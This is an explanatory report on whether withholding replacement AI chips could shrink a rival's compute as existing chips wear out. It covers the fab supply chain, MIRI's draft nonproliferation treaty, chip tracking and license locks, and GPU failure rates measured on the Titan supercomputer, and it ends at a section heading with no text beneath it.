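# Fab control and AI chip wear-out: could a cut-off of replacements reverse the spread of computing power?

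## How a supply cut-off could shrink a rival's computing power

AI chips are processors specialized for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips. These chips supply most of the world's compute, the computing power available for AI work. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

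Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that widespread proliferation of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible". Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, states may stockpile ahead of a ban, and armed forces may refuse to let inspectors into their data centers. But a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and Barnett judges that tracking their output would take considerably less effort than finding the chips that buyers already hold.

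That contrast suggests a slower method than recall. Chips fail, age and fall behind newer designs, so an actor that controlled the supply of replacements could refuse to sell them and wait for a rival's computing power to shrink. It would not have to find hidden chips, because those wear out too. The length of the wait depends on how often chips fail, how many replacements get through anyway, and how soon the rival could make its own.

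### The path of one chip

Nvidia, an American company, designs AI chips such as the Blackwell GPU but leaves the manufacturing to others. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Nvidia's designs made up about half of all AI chips sold and over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use. Huawei, which relies on a separate manufacturing chain because of American export controls, accounted for roughly 6 percent of the chips in 2025.

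Lithography then transfers the design onto silicon. A machine projects light from a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material, a chemical process etches the pattern in, and the factory repeats the cycle for each layer of the chip. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print most layers, but the finest layers of the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the world's only manufacturer of EUV machines, according to the *Strategic report* in its annual report for 2025.

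Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) buys those machines and runs the fabs, the factories that turn wafers into chips. It has about 90 percent of the world's capacity at the most advanced processes, according to Epoch AI. Its share of all contract chipmaking is lower but still rising, and reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market researcher TrendForce, cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts the next two companies, South Korea's Samsung and China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, at 5.9 percent and 5.4 percent.

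An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that keep it supplied with data. Three companies make most of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026); the shares are rounded. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that put Samsung ahead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion to SK hynix's $7.6 billion. Their order hardly matters for a cut-off, since both companies are South Korean and together they hold more than four fifths of the market.

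Packaging joins the processor and the memory. Nvidia's chips use a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), so TSMC controls this step as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies packaging as the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI found that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor dies. Rationing advanced wafers would therefore affect phones and laptops as well as AI, while rationing HBM or CoWoS would affect AI chips almost exclusively.

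The finished GPU ships about eight weeks after packaging and most likely ends up in an American data center. Of all AI compute sold since 2022, 72 percent went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Why EUV is the hardest step to replace

The physics of lithography comes down to one formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

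CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the smallest feature a machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ covers everything else about the process. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometers and put a film of water under the lens to raise NA to about 1.35. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometers with an NA of 0.33. At the same k₁, the EUV machine prints features about three and a half times finer.

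A chipmaker without EUV can still make advanced chips by splitting one layer's pattern across several DUV exposures, a technique known as multiple patterning. This takes more masks and process steps and lowers the yield of working chips, which is why ASML's customers have moved their critical layers to single EUV exposures. Denying a rival EUV therefore makes its advanced chips scarcer and more expensive but does not by itself stop production.

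ASML's EUV machine would be hard to copy. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air, so the light has to travel through a vacuum. Making the light is even harder. According to Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022), a company history for ASML, a laser hits droplets of molten tin, each of them twice, 50,000 times a second, and turns them into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The light then bounces off mirrors that ASML gets only from the German firm Zeiss. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes the projection mirror as the smoothest surface humans have ever made, and TrendForce calls ASML's dependence on Zeiss absolute. Another German firm, Trumpf, builds the laser. A newcomer would have to reproduce these suppliers' work as well as ASML's own.

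EUV lithography took more than three decades to get from the first images to a consumer product. The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. ASML started its program in 1997, shipped prototypes in 2006 and shipped a pre-production machine in 2010. The first consumer product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, came out in 2019. A follower could skip part of that process. Early researchers tried wavelengths from 4 to 40 nanometers and met open disbelief from colleagues, while anyone starting today knows that EUV is possible and which wavelength works. But nine of ASML's 22 years came after it had a working machine at a customer's site. Hofman attributes those years to the struggle for productivity and to the time chipmakers needed to adapt their masks, light-sensitive coatings and design software. A follower would still have to do most of that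 work, and would need advanced fabs willing to run wafers on an immature tool. China is attempting it, though Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, two analysts at the Georgetown research center CSET, still call lithography "the critical chokepoint".

Lithography machines also last a long time. About 95 percent of those ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Refusing to sell a rival chips cuts its purchases at once, but refusing to sell it machines leaves its existing fabs running and only limits how far they can grow or advance.

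### Who could cut off whom

The United States alone could be the controller, the party that denies others new chips or the machines to make them. Its companies design most AI chips, and it has restricted sales of advanced ones to China since October 2022. But the main fabs are in Taiwan, most HBM comes from South Korean companies, and the EUV machines come from ASML in the Netherlands. US control over these foreign suppliers is indirect and rests partly on American parts in the EUV machines. Hofman notes that the droplet generator, sensors and mask-handling stages come from the United States. Without them, ASML would have trouble delivering machines to anyone.

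American policy has also wavered. According to Epoch AI, the government tightened its chip rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. Because a cut-off works by waiting for the rival's existing chips to wear out, the controller would need to hold one position for far longer than the United States has.

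A coalition of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would have more control over chip supply. It would include the home country of every dominant firm in the supply chain, as well as Japan's Nikon, the main alternative to ASML in older kinds of lithography. Several of these governments already restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The only sizeable supply chain outside the coalition would be the Chinese one that runs through SMIC and Huawei. A coalition of the United States and China would also include that chain, but it would still need Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean cooperation. Its purpose would presumably be different, since the two powers would be restraining each other and denying chips to everyone who stayed out.

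Most discussion of a cut-off assumes that the target is a state, usually China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, which implies that a rupture would also harm the United States. A firm would be harder to cut off. Most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a ban on selling chips to a developer would achieve little unless it also covered the cloud companies that rent them out.

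A supply cut-off would be least effective against dispersed private owners. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but Barnett points out that a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it once it is trained. Nearly all of these owners' GPUs would have to wear out before the owners lost the use of a model they already had.

### Stock, failures and inflow

The bookkeeping is the same for any target. Its stock is the set of working chips it holds, and its inflow is whatever it adds in a year by making, buying or smuggling. Next year's stock equals this year's stock, minus the chips that fail, plus the inflow:

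Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ − aSₜ + Iₜ

Here S is the stock, I the inflow and a the attrition rate, the share of the stock that permanently fails in a year. Operators of supercomputers and AI clusters have measured that rate, and this example assumes 5 percent. A target with a million chips then loses 50,000 in the first year. If it smuggles or builds 50,000 a year, its stock does not shrink in absolute terms. If it gets only 20,000 a year, its stock declines toward I/a, the level at which failures equal inflow. That level is 400,000 chips in this example, and it is zero only if the cut-off is complete.

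Counting chips understates the inflow of computing power, because replacements are usually newer than the chips they replace. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. At that pace, one current chip does the work of roughly ten five-year-old chips, so a small number of smuggled chips can make up for many that wear out. Both stock and inflow are therefore better measured in units of compute, and analysts commonly use the Nvidia H100, released in 2022, as the unit.

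### What would count as a reversal

People who speak of reversing the spread of compute may have any of three outcomes in mind, and each of them needs different conditions.

In an absolute reversal, the target ends up with less working compute than it had before. This requires chips to fail faster than new ones arrive, year after year.

A relative reversal is a fall in the target's share of world compute, which can happen even if none of its chips fail. The compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a state holds 10 percent of the world's stock and a cut-off stops that stock from growing, while everyone else's grows at that rate. After a year, the state's share would be about 4 percent. Nearly all of that fall would come from growth elsewhere, so the effect would weaken if the AI building boom slowed.

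Obsolete chips still run but are too outdated to matter. Epoch AI found that the median leading chip drops out of frontier training 3.9 years after its release, but that figure describes buyers who could get something better. A target without newer chips would have strong reason to keep using its old ones, and the lack of newer ones would mean higher power bills and slower training runs.

Meanwhile, better methods keep raising algorithmic efficiency, the AI capability that a given amount of compute yields. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability shrinks between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Even at the bottom of that range, a target that lost half its chips in a year could end it with one and a half times its former effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), provided it kept up with the new methods. It could then train a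 more capable model than before, even though its position relative to rivals would have collapsed.

### Why the answer bears on lock-in

Lock-in occurs when one group's power or values become permanent. AI could make it more likely by letting hardware do the work of people. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that national power will come to depend on how capable a state's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A state far enough ahead might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, which would leave its rivals subject to its will, and AI-driven surveillance might sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

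Wide access to compute is one check on such an outcome, since states and firms with their own chips can run AI systems without anyone's permission. If wear-out does disable chips that can't be replaced, this check will last only as long as the existing hardware. A group that controlled the fabs could then remove it by withholding replacements, without invading anyone or confiscating anything. Much of the compute is also in one country, so the check is weaker than it would appear from a count of 20 million chips.

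A cut-off that works slowly also gives the targeted state time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a bid for monopoly could tempt rivals to strike while they still can, through sabotage or attacks on data centers. A state whose stock of chips was shrinking would face the same temptation, and would be better able to act on it in the first year than in the tenth.

Others want to use the same control over chip supply for restraint. Barnett proposes that governments keep the option of prohibiting training runs above a certain size, which requires them to know where new chips go. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, much as governments have tried to do with uranium. Old chips in unknown locations are a lasting problem for both plans, so it would help if those chips wore out on their own.

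A state that seeks dominance only needs its rival's computing power to shrink relative to its own, which happens quickly as its own stock grows. A coalition that wants to prevent dangerous AI anywhere needs the target's computing power to fall below the amount needed for a dangerous model, and algorithmic progress keeps lowering that amount. Fab control therefore looks better suited to domination than to safety, unless the coalition can also slow algorithmic research.

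## A proposal that counts on wear-out: MIRI's draft agreement

One of the clearest statements of this idea is a draft treaty that the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published on November 18, 2025. MIRI is a research organization in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of AI training runs, track AI chips and restrict research into more capable AI. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they want the halt to last until someone can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. They concede that the political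 will for such a treaty does not exist yet. MIRI published a shorter version, *Summary* (2026), in May 2026.

Under the draft, members could not use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train a model, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. The authors consider smaller clusters tolerable because 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach the training limit.

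On November 25, 2025, the same MIRI team published a companion post, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?*, about whether a country could stay out of the agreement and race ahead to artificial superintelligence (ASI). MIRI argues that chips "break down with use and become obsolete with age", so countries outside the coalition can expect their stock of useful AI hardware to gradually shrink. If the coalition also withholds new chips, it should eventually supervise a large majority of the hardware that matters.

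The MIRI team does not expect wear-out to disarm a major AI power. It says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of AI chips join the agreement, and it would use sanctions, cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, the destruction of hardware against anyone who still races for superintelligence. Wear-out is meant for the chips that remain outside the agreement after these measures.

### How the coalition would withhold replacements

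Inspectors would track each AI chip from the production of its processor and memory, through packaging, testing and assembly, to its installation in a declared facility. A fab that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales to anyone else would be subject to a presumption of denial.

The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter. Even a sale between two members would need the consent of the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say the rules differ because AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones for many. The long working life of ASML's machines supports this caution. Scher and colleagues also worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry with imported machines and then leave. A departing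 member would therefore have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts from them without permission. Governments might buy broken chips at a discount to keep others from repairing them. These rules matter for a cut-off because spare parts lower the attrition rate. But they bind only members, so a country outside the coalition could still strip its broken servers for parts to keep the others running.

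The Council could cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, but the cap would leave members room for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion". Their stock would hold steady or grow a little while everyone else's shrank. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use, unless the coalition banned that too.

If the coalition could not track production or stop smuggling, it could fall back on banning all new AI chips. Smugglers would then have no new chips to divert, but the world would lose the benefits of those chips, and inspectors would still have to check that fabs were not making them. Coalition members would also be unable to replace their own AI chips as they wore out. Scher and colleagues also consider a harsher option, in which governments decommission existing chips and the supply chain behind them. A country that wanted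 to build superintelligence might then need a decade or more to create the infrastructure. Scher and colleagues decided against this option because they believe inspectors can track chips and verify how they are used, so the world need not give up the benefits of existing AI.

### A decline without dates

Neither the draft nor the companion post gives a failure rate for AI chips or a date by which an outsider's stock would have fallen by a given amount. The claim that chips last a few years is unsourced. The same wording appears in the treaty text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The claim also does not distinguish chips that fail from working chips that their owners replace, and a country cut off from new chips would keep the working ones.

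The companion post counts on chips becoming obsolete as well as breaking down, but the agreement would slow obsolescence by restricting research into faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. Once those restrictions took hold, the coalition's chips would largely stop improving, and an outsider's old chips would fall behind only as far as the best designs of that moment. The cap on production would also keep the coalition's stock from growing quickly. In today's market, a country cut off from new chips loses ground mainly because everyone else's computing power is growing fast. Under MIRI's agreement that growth would nearly end, so the cut-off would have to rely mostly on the outsider's chips physically failing.

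A falling share of world compute would not satisfy the authors either. They write that governments must track down old chips as well as new ones because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Reducing that number is the hardest of the three kinds of reversal to achieve, since newer chips elsewhere do not lower it.

### Old chips are harder to find than new ones

Wear-out would be most useful against chips that nobody can find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine which parts of an AI treaty governments could enforce, and judge that the search for hidden chips would fail first. They note that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips and could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Further investigation would account for many of the rest, but they expect on the order of a million to remain untraced.

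Larger data centers are easier for a government to find. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images detected every data center above 10 megawatts, the power draw of roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Small clusters are also slower. The table compares their visibility with the time that Scher and colleagues calculate each would need to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

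| Cluster size (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach the training limit | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | a very large site, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | large cooling plants, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 117 days | a 12-meter shipping container |
| 16 | 2 years | less still |

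If a state hides 10,000 H100s and 90 percent of them fail, the remaining 1,000 can still reach the limit in 12 days. Failures would have to remove 99.8 percent of the cluster to bring it down to 16 chips, the size the draft tolerates. That would take about 125 years at a constant failure rate of 5 percent a year, and 29 years at 20 percent. The authors set the limit low on purpose, so a much smaller loss might be enough to keep the state from training a dangerous model. They also say that nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model would require.

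New production is far easier to control. Because so few plants can supply AI chips, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could stop them in the worst case. If every new chip went into a monitored facility, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. Barnett adds that governments can keep that search from growing by steering small buyers toward cloud computing, which keeps the chips in a few large data centers.

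A secret factory could undermine this, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider one infeasible today because a plant that makes frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. They expect that to remain true in the coming years. If AI developers came to need much less computing power, a smaller and cruder fab might be enough, and a state could perhaps hide it. Even then, they argue, the fab would be easier to find than the data centers that used its chips. Barnett sees a risk that a new manufacturing method could do without giant fabs, but he thinks this is unlikely in the near term because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

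These sources are not fully independent, because Barnett co-wrote MIRI's draft, and Koopmanschap and Barten start from the draft's production controls, which they treat as technically sufficient. They do not estimate how small a useful covert fab could be. Their judgment also applies only to secret fabs. If a state built a fab openly, the coalition could only deny it machines and materials, or threaten force.

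### Better methods outside the coalition

The companion post concedes that progress in AI algorithms outside the coalition could cancel out its advantage in computing power. MIRI expects this to take "many years of research by a compute-poor rogue state". That is slower than the pace the draft uses to justify a ban on research, a threefold drop each year in the compute needed for a given capability. After a little over four years at that pace, 16 H100s could do in a week what now takes them two years. At a 5 percent annual failure rate, about 13 of the 16 would still be working by then.

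"Many years" is therefore plausible only if research outside the coalition is much slower than research has been worldwide. To slow that research, the draft would require members to stop their citizens and companies from funding, teaching or assisting prohibited research anywhere. Members would also keep track of people with the relevant skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and think it may be feasible to track what a significant fraction of the top researchers are doing.

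A single discovery could still undermine the plan. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required computation about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Barnett notes that researchers could move to countries that refuse oversight, and that restrictions on people would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research. So denying chips helps only for a limited time, and how long depends largely on whether the research ban holds.

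### Which chips would the coalition have to deny?

The draft defines AI chips as integrated circuits designed mainly for AI, but says the term may include other hardware that can be repurposed. It leaves the exact definition to an annex that nobody has written, and its authors acknowledge that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips. The agreement largely avoids this problem for its members by basing its rules on what a cluster can do. If a cluster's chips can train or run AI and together exceed 16 H100s in speed or memory, the owner must submit to monitoring, whatever the chips were originally for.

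An exporter cannot use that test, because it sells chips one by one and does not know what the buyer will connect them to. Phone processors are made in the same factories as AI chips, sometimes with the same manufacturing process. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell them apart, since AI chips have large amounts of HBM and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. They are describing current designs, which will change.

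Gaming graphics cards are harder to control. They can run and train AI models, but most use cheaper memory than HBM, so rationing HBM would barely affect them. The draft deliberately exempts hobbyists and games consoles, and calls only for "reasonable" monitoring of sales of chips more powerful than one H100. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards from their analysis and leave it to others to find out whether such cards could undermine a treaty. Barnett thinks control through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

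The draft would also require the coalition to authorize every sale of ordinary chips made on a 28-nanometer process or finer, and of the machines that make them, to countries outside the coalition. The 28-nanometer process is several generations older than the 5-nanometer one behind most AI chips, so the rule would cover phones, laptops and many other electronics. The coalition could approve most such sales, but graphics cards might then get through among them. If it refused, it would be withholding everyday technology from whole populations to keep a small number of AI projects from growing, and those countries would have a much stronger reason to build their own fabs. The draft does not estimate how much harm either choice would do.

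The choice would get harder with time. The authors expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous unless algorithmic progress halted. They doubt that governments could monitor these machines and think it would be morally undesirable to try. A cut-off could hardly begin then either, because consumer hardware is already in homes and offices everywhere.

### Licenses that expire

Governments would not have to wait for chips to wear out if chipmakers could build in an end date. Scher and colleagues mention a licensing scheme in which every new AI chip would contain a hardware lock and need regular approval from several governments to keep working. If a country left the agreement, the others could stop approving its licenses. The researchers' draft does not include the scheme, but they list it as an option for governments worried about withdrawals, along with switches that would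 let American and Chinese officials permanently shut off each other's clusters. Three of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also include licenses, in their case ones that a chip's built-in software can check without an internet connection.

With one-year licenses, all of a country's licensed chips would stop working within a year of the first refusal. In terms of stock and inflow, the controller could raise the attrition rate to 100 percent on a date it chose. It could also reverse the cut-off by renewing the licenses, which it couldn't do for chips that had burned out. That makes expiring licenses a much better bargaining tool than wear-out, but also a more dangerous one if the controller is a government that wants obedience.

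None of this applies to chips already sold. Current chips have some security features that could support tracking, but their owners would have to install new software first and could decline. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the tracking with security patches, which might persuade individuals but not a government with something to hide. They also think a determined state could probably defeat the protections on current chips. They hope engineers could retrofit old chips within one to two years, but only if the authorities already know where the chips are.

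New chips with reliable locks are also years away. The draft cites a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues, which estimated that controls able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. A year later, Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress and thought development would still take two to five years. Replacing existing chips with secure ones might take another four years. Until then, every new chip adds to the stock that only wear-out or confiscation can reduce.

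### Who would control the coalition?

The two governments could also use these arrangements to dominate other countries. They would decide who may own advanced chips, and could attack anyone who tried to build superintelligence without permission. MIRI's *The Coalition* calls this a defensive military coalition and compares it with past alliances between former enemies who faced a common threat, but countries outside it might not see it as defensive.

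Scher and colleagues respond to the related charge that their plan would enable authoritarianism. They accept that governments could abuse centralized data centers, monitored training runs and lists of AI researchers, and they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. They mainly argue that having no agreement would be worse. In that case, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in existence.

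That is a reasonable answer to someone who worries about a race between AI companies, but it does not address what the United States and China could do to everyone else. The draft does limit them, because the training cap applies to their own companies, each can veto the other's proposals, and the rules on the use of force forbid annexation and regime change. But the two governments also judge whether an attack was justified, and they can amend the agreement without a vote of the other members. Nothing in the text would stop them from agreeing to lift the cap for themselves and keep it for others.

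The main safeguard is therefore the rivalry between the two governments. That rivalry would matter more each year, because wear-out would leave everyone outside the coalition with fewer working chips if the two powers decided to use their position for something other than safety.

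## How fast chips fail: the Titan supercomputer and later AI clusters

MIRI's draft gives no failure rate for AI chips, but operators of large computers have recorded some. The longest detailed public record for GPUs comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran 18,688 of them between 2012 and 2019. Records from Titan and the few other machines with usable data suggest that from under 1 percent to 10 percent of chips fail permanently each year, well below the rates quoted in the press and used in at least one economic model.

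### What wears out

A GPU has no moving parts apart from the fans or pumps that cool it, but current and heat slowly damage it. Inside the processor, electrons flowing through very thin metal wires push atoms along with them until a wire thins and breaks, an effect known as electromigration. Engineers estimate the average time to failure with Black's equation:

MTTF = A × J⁻ⁿ × exp(Eₐ / kT)

J is the current density in the wire, T the absolute temperature, Eₐ the energy it takes to move an atom and k Boltzmann's constant. A and n depend on the metal and the manufacturing process. If Eₐ is 0.7 electronvolts, a common textbook value, cooling the wire from 85°C to 75°C nearly doubles its expected life.

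The insulating film inside each transistor also degrades. Voltage across it creates defects until enough of them line up to let current through. The HBM stacks beside the processor have the same problems, and they also depend on thousands of tiny vertical connections that can crack.

A card can fail outside the silicon too. The chip, its package and the circuit board expand by different amounts when they heat up, so each cycle of heating and cooling strains the solder that joins them. The board also carries hundreds of small parts, such as resistors and capacitors, that cost a few cents each, and the failure of one can disable a card worth thousands of dollars.

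Nobody can repair a broken wire inside a processor, and replacing an HBM stack would mean taking apart a package that wasn't designed for it. Chipmakers compensate by building in spares. Nvidia's A100 generation can replace up to 512 faulty rows of memory with spare ones, according to Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. But a skilled technician can often fix faults on the circuit board by reheating a cracked solder joint or replacing a dead resistor. Data centers seldom do this while they can buy a new card, but a country under a cut-off would have a strong reason to.

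### Most errors are not failures

A stray particle can flip a bit in a healthy memory chip. Error-correcting code repairs a single flipped bit but can only detect two flipped bits in the same word, and the program then usually crashes. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that Oak Ridge staff removed a GPU only after several of these double-bit errors.

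Counting every fault as a dead chip would greatly overstate attrition on Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In the machine's early years its manufacturer, Cray, replaced every main processor that reported a fault. Later tests showed that most of the removed processors worked, and from 2017 technicians tried a reboot first. *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability*, by Bode, King and colleagues, reports that only 140 of 1,525 processor faults came from dead processors. For GPUs, a reboot was enough in about two thirds of cases, so only the remaining third belongs in an attrition rate.

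### The resistor that crippled Titan

Each of Titan's nodes paired an AMD processor with an Nvidia K20X GPU. The nodes filled 200 cabinets, in eight rows of 25, and each cabinet held three stacked cages. Cold air entered at the bottom and warmed as it rose, so GPUs of the same model did the same kind of work at different temperatures for almost seven years.

Titan needed three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly of the GPUs and one on their circuit boards, according to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020). Oak Ridge Today reported an early defect in the connectors that linked the processors. They contained too much gold, which weakened the solder until it cracked. Titan had about 20,000 of these connectors, with roughly 100 pins each.

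Titan then ran better than its operators had expected, failing about once a week instead of once a day. In the second half of 2015, GPU failures began to climb, and at the worst point Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day. It had been in service for about three and a half years.

The failures came from a resistor on the GPU boards. It was an ordinary type instead of one that resists sulfur, and silver sulfide formed on it until the circuit broke. Wang, Oral and colleagues report in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that the failure was permanent and could happen on an idle GPU, because the resistor only needed to be carrying current. The GPU chips themselves were sound, but Oak Ridge replaced whole modules because the resistor was difficult to repair.

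Replacements were hard to get because Nvidia had stopped making the K20X. For a while Oak Ridge was in roughly the position of a country under a cut-off, with an aging stock and no supplier. Nvidia and its partners eventually found or manufactured enough cards to replace 9,500 GPUs by July 2017. Until December 2016 the laboratory had replaced GPUs only after they failed. It then began removing the ones most likely to fail next, and failures dropped within a month, according to *High Performance Computing Facility Operational Assessment 2016* (Adamson, Barker and colleagues, 2017). Nvidia chose which GPUs to remove using a model based on age, location and exposure to heat. The model was more than 90 percent accurate when failures peaked.

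Titan had 9,500 new GPUs and still had 9,188 old ones. For planning, Zimmer and colleagues assumed one failure a day among the new GPUs and five a day among the old, which comes to about 4 percent of the new and 20 percent of the old over a year. Some of those failures would have been temporary errors, so both figures probably overstate permanent losses.

Titan also shows that unreliable chips disrupt work while they are still in use. A program running on 4,000 GPUs usually stops if any one of them fails. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that such a program would average 57 hours between failures on new GPUs but only 11 hours on old ones. Users responded by running smaller jobs or reserving spare nodes, and from July 2017 the laboratory steered its largest jobs toward the newer GPUs. A country with an aging stock could also run smaller training jobs or reserve spare nodes, but it would have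 no new GPUs for its largest jobs.

### Counting the GPUs that did not fail

In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) analyzed the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed in Titan before 2016. Of these, 1,127 lost their connection to the main processor and 3,093 had double-bit memory errors, both typical signs of the bad resistor. That is a total of 4,220 recorded failures, or 22 percent of these GPUs.

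The other 15,099 had no recorded failure when observation ended, because someone had removed them or Titan had shut down. Statisticians call such observations censored. If a GPU ran for five years before Oak Ridge unplugged it, it would have lasted longer than five years, but nobody knows how much longer. Leaving it out of the calculation would discard evidence about the most durable units, and counting its removal as a failure would understate its lifespan.

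The Kaplan–Meier method, which Ostrouchov and colleagues used, deals with this by recalculating survival each time something fails:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of GPUs still under observation just before the i-th failure time, dᵢ is the number that fail then, and the product runs over all failure times up to t. If 10,000 GPUs are running and 50 fail at once, the survival estimate falls by half a percent. A GPU removed in working order counts in nᵢ until the day of its removal, which does not lower the estimate.

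The resulting curves show that survival depended heavily on where a GPU sat. The software engineer Sean Goedecke reads the curves, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, as showing that over 95 percent of GPUs in the lowest, coolest cages survived three years. After six years, more than 90 percent of those at the bottom of these cages were still working, compared with just over 60 percent of those at the top, although all were the same model. At a constant rate, those six-year figures correspond to annual losses of about 2 percent and 8 percent.

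Min and colleagues also found that GPUs lasted longer in the lower cages, and that those in rows next to open space outlasted those in rows near a wall, where heat probably escaped more slowly. Failures also followed the order in which Titan's network linked the cabinets. The scheduler tended to give each job a connected block of nodes, so GPUs close together on the network shared a workload. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats cooling and workload as separate influences on a GPU's life.

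Titan's GPUs became more likely to fail as they aged. Min and colleagues fitted Weibull distributions, in which a number called the shape describes how the risk of failure changes with age. A shape of 1 means constant risk. Their estimates imply a shape of about 5 for lost connections and 7 for the early wave of memory errors. With a shape of 5, the risk grows with the fourth power of age, so a four-year-old GPU is 16 times as likely to fail in the next month as a two-year-old one. This rise fits a part that corrodes for years and then breaks. It can't be assumed for chips without the bad resistor, and even on Titan the memory errors included a second, much more scattered group.

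The survival curves may somewhat overstate how long the GPUs last. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that removing a GPU is unrelated to how soon it would have failed, but Oak Ridge removed the GPUs it expected to fail next. Adjusting for the GPUs' position and age corrects some of this bias, though perhaps not all.

### Does Titan support a 30 percent attrition rate?

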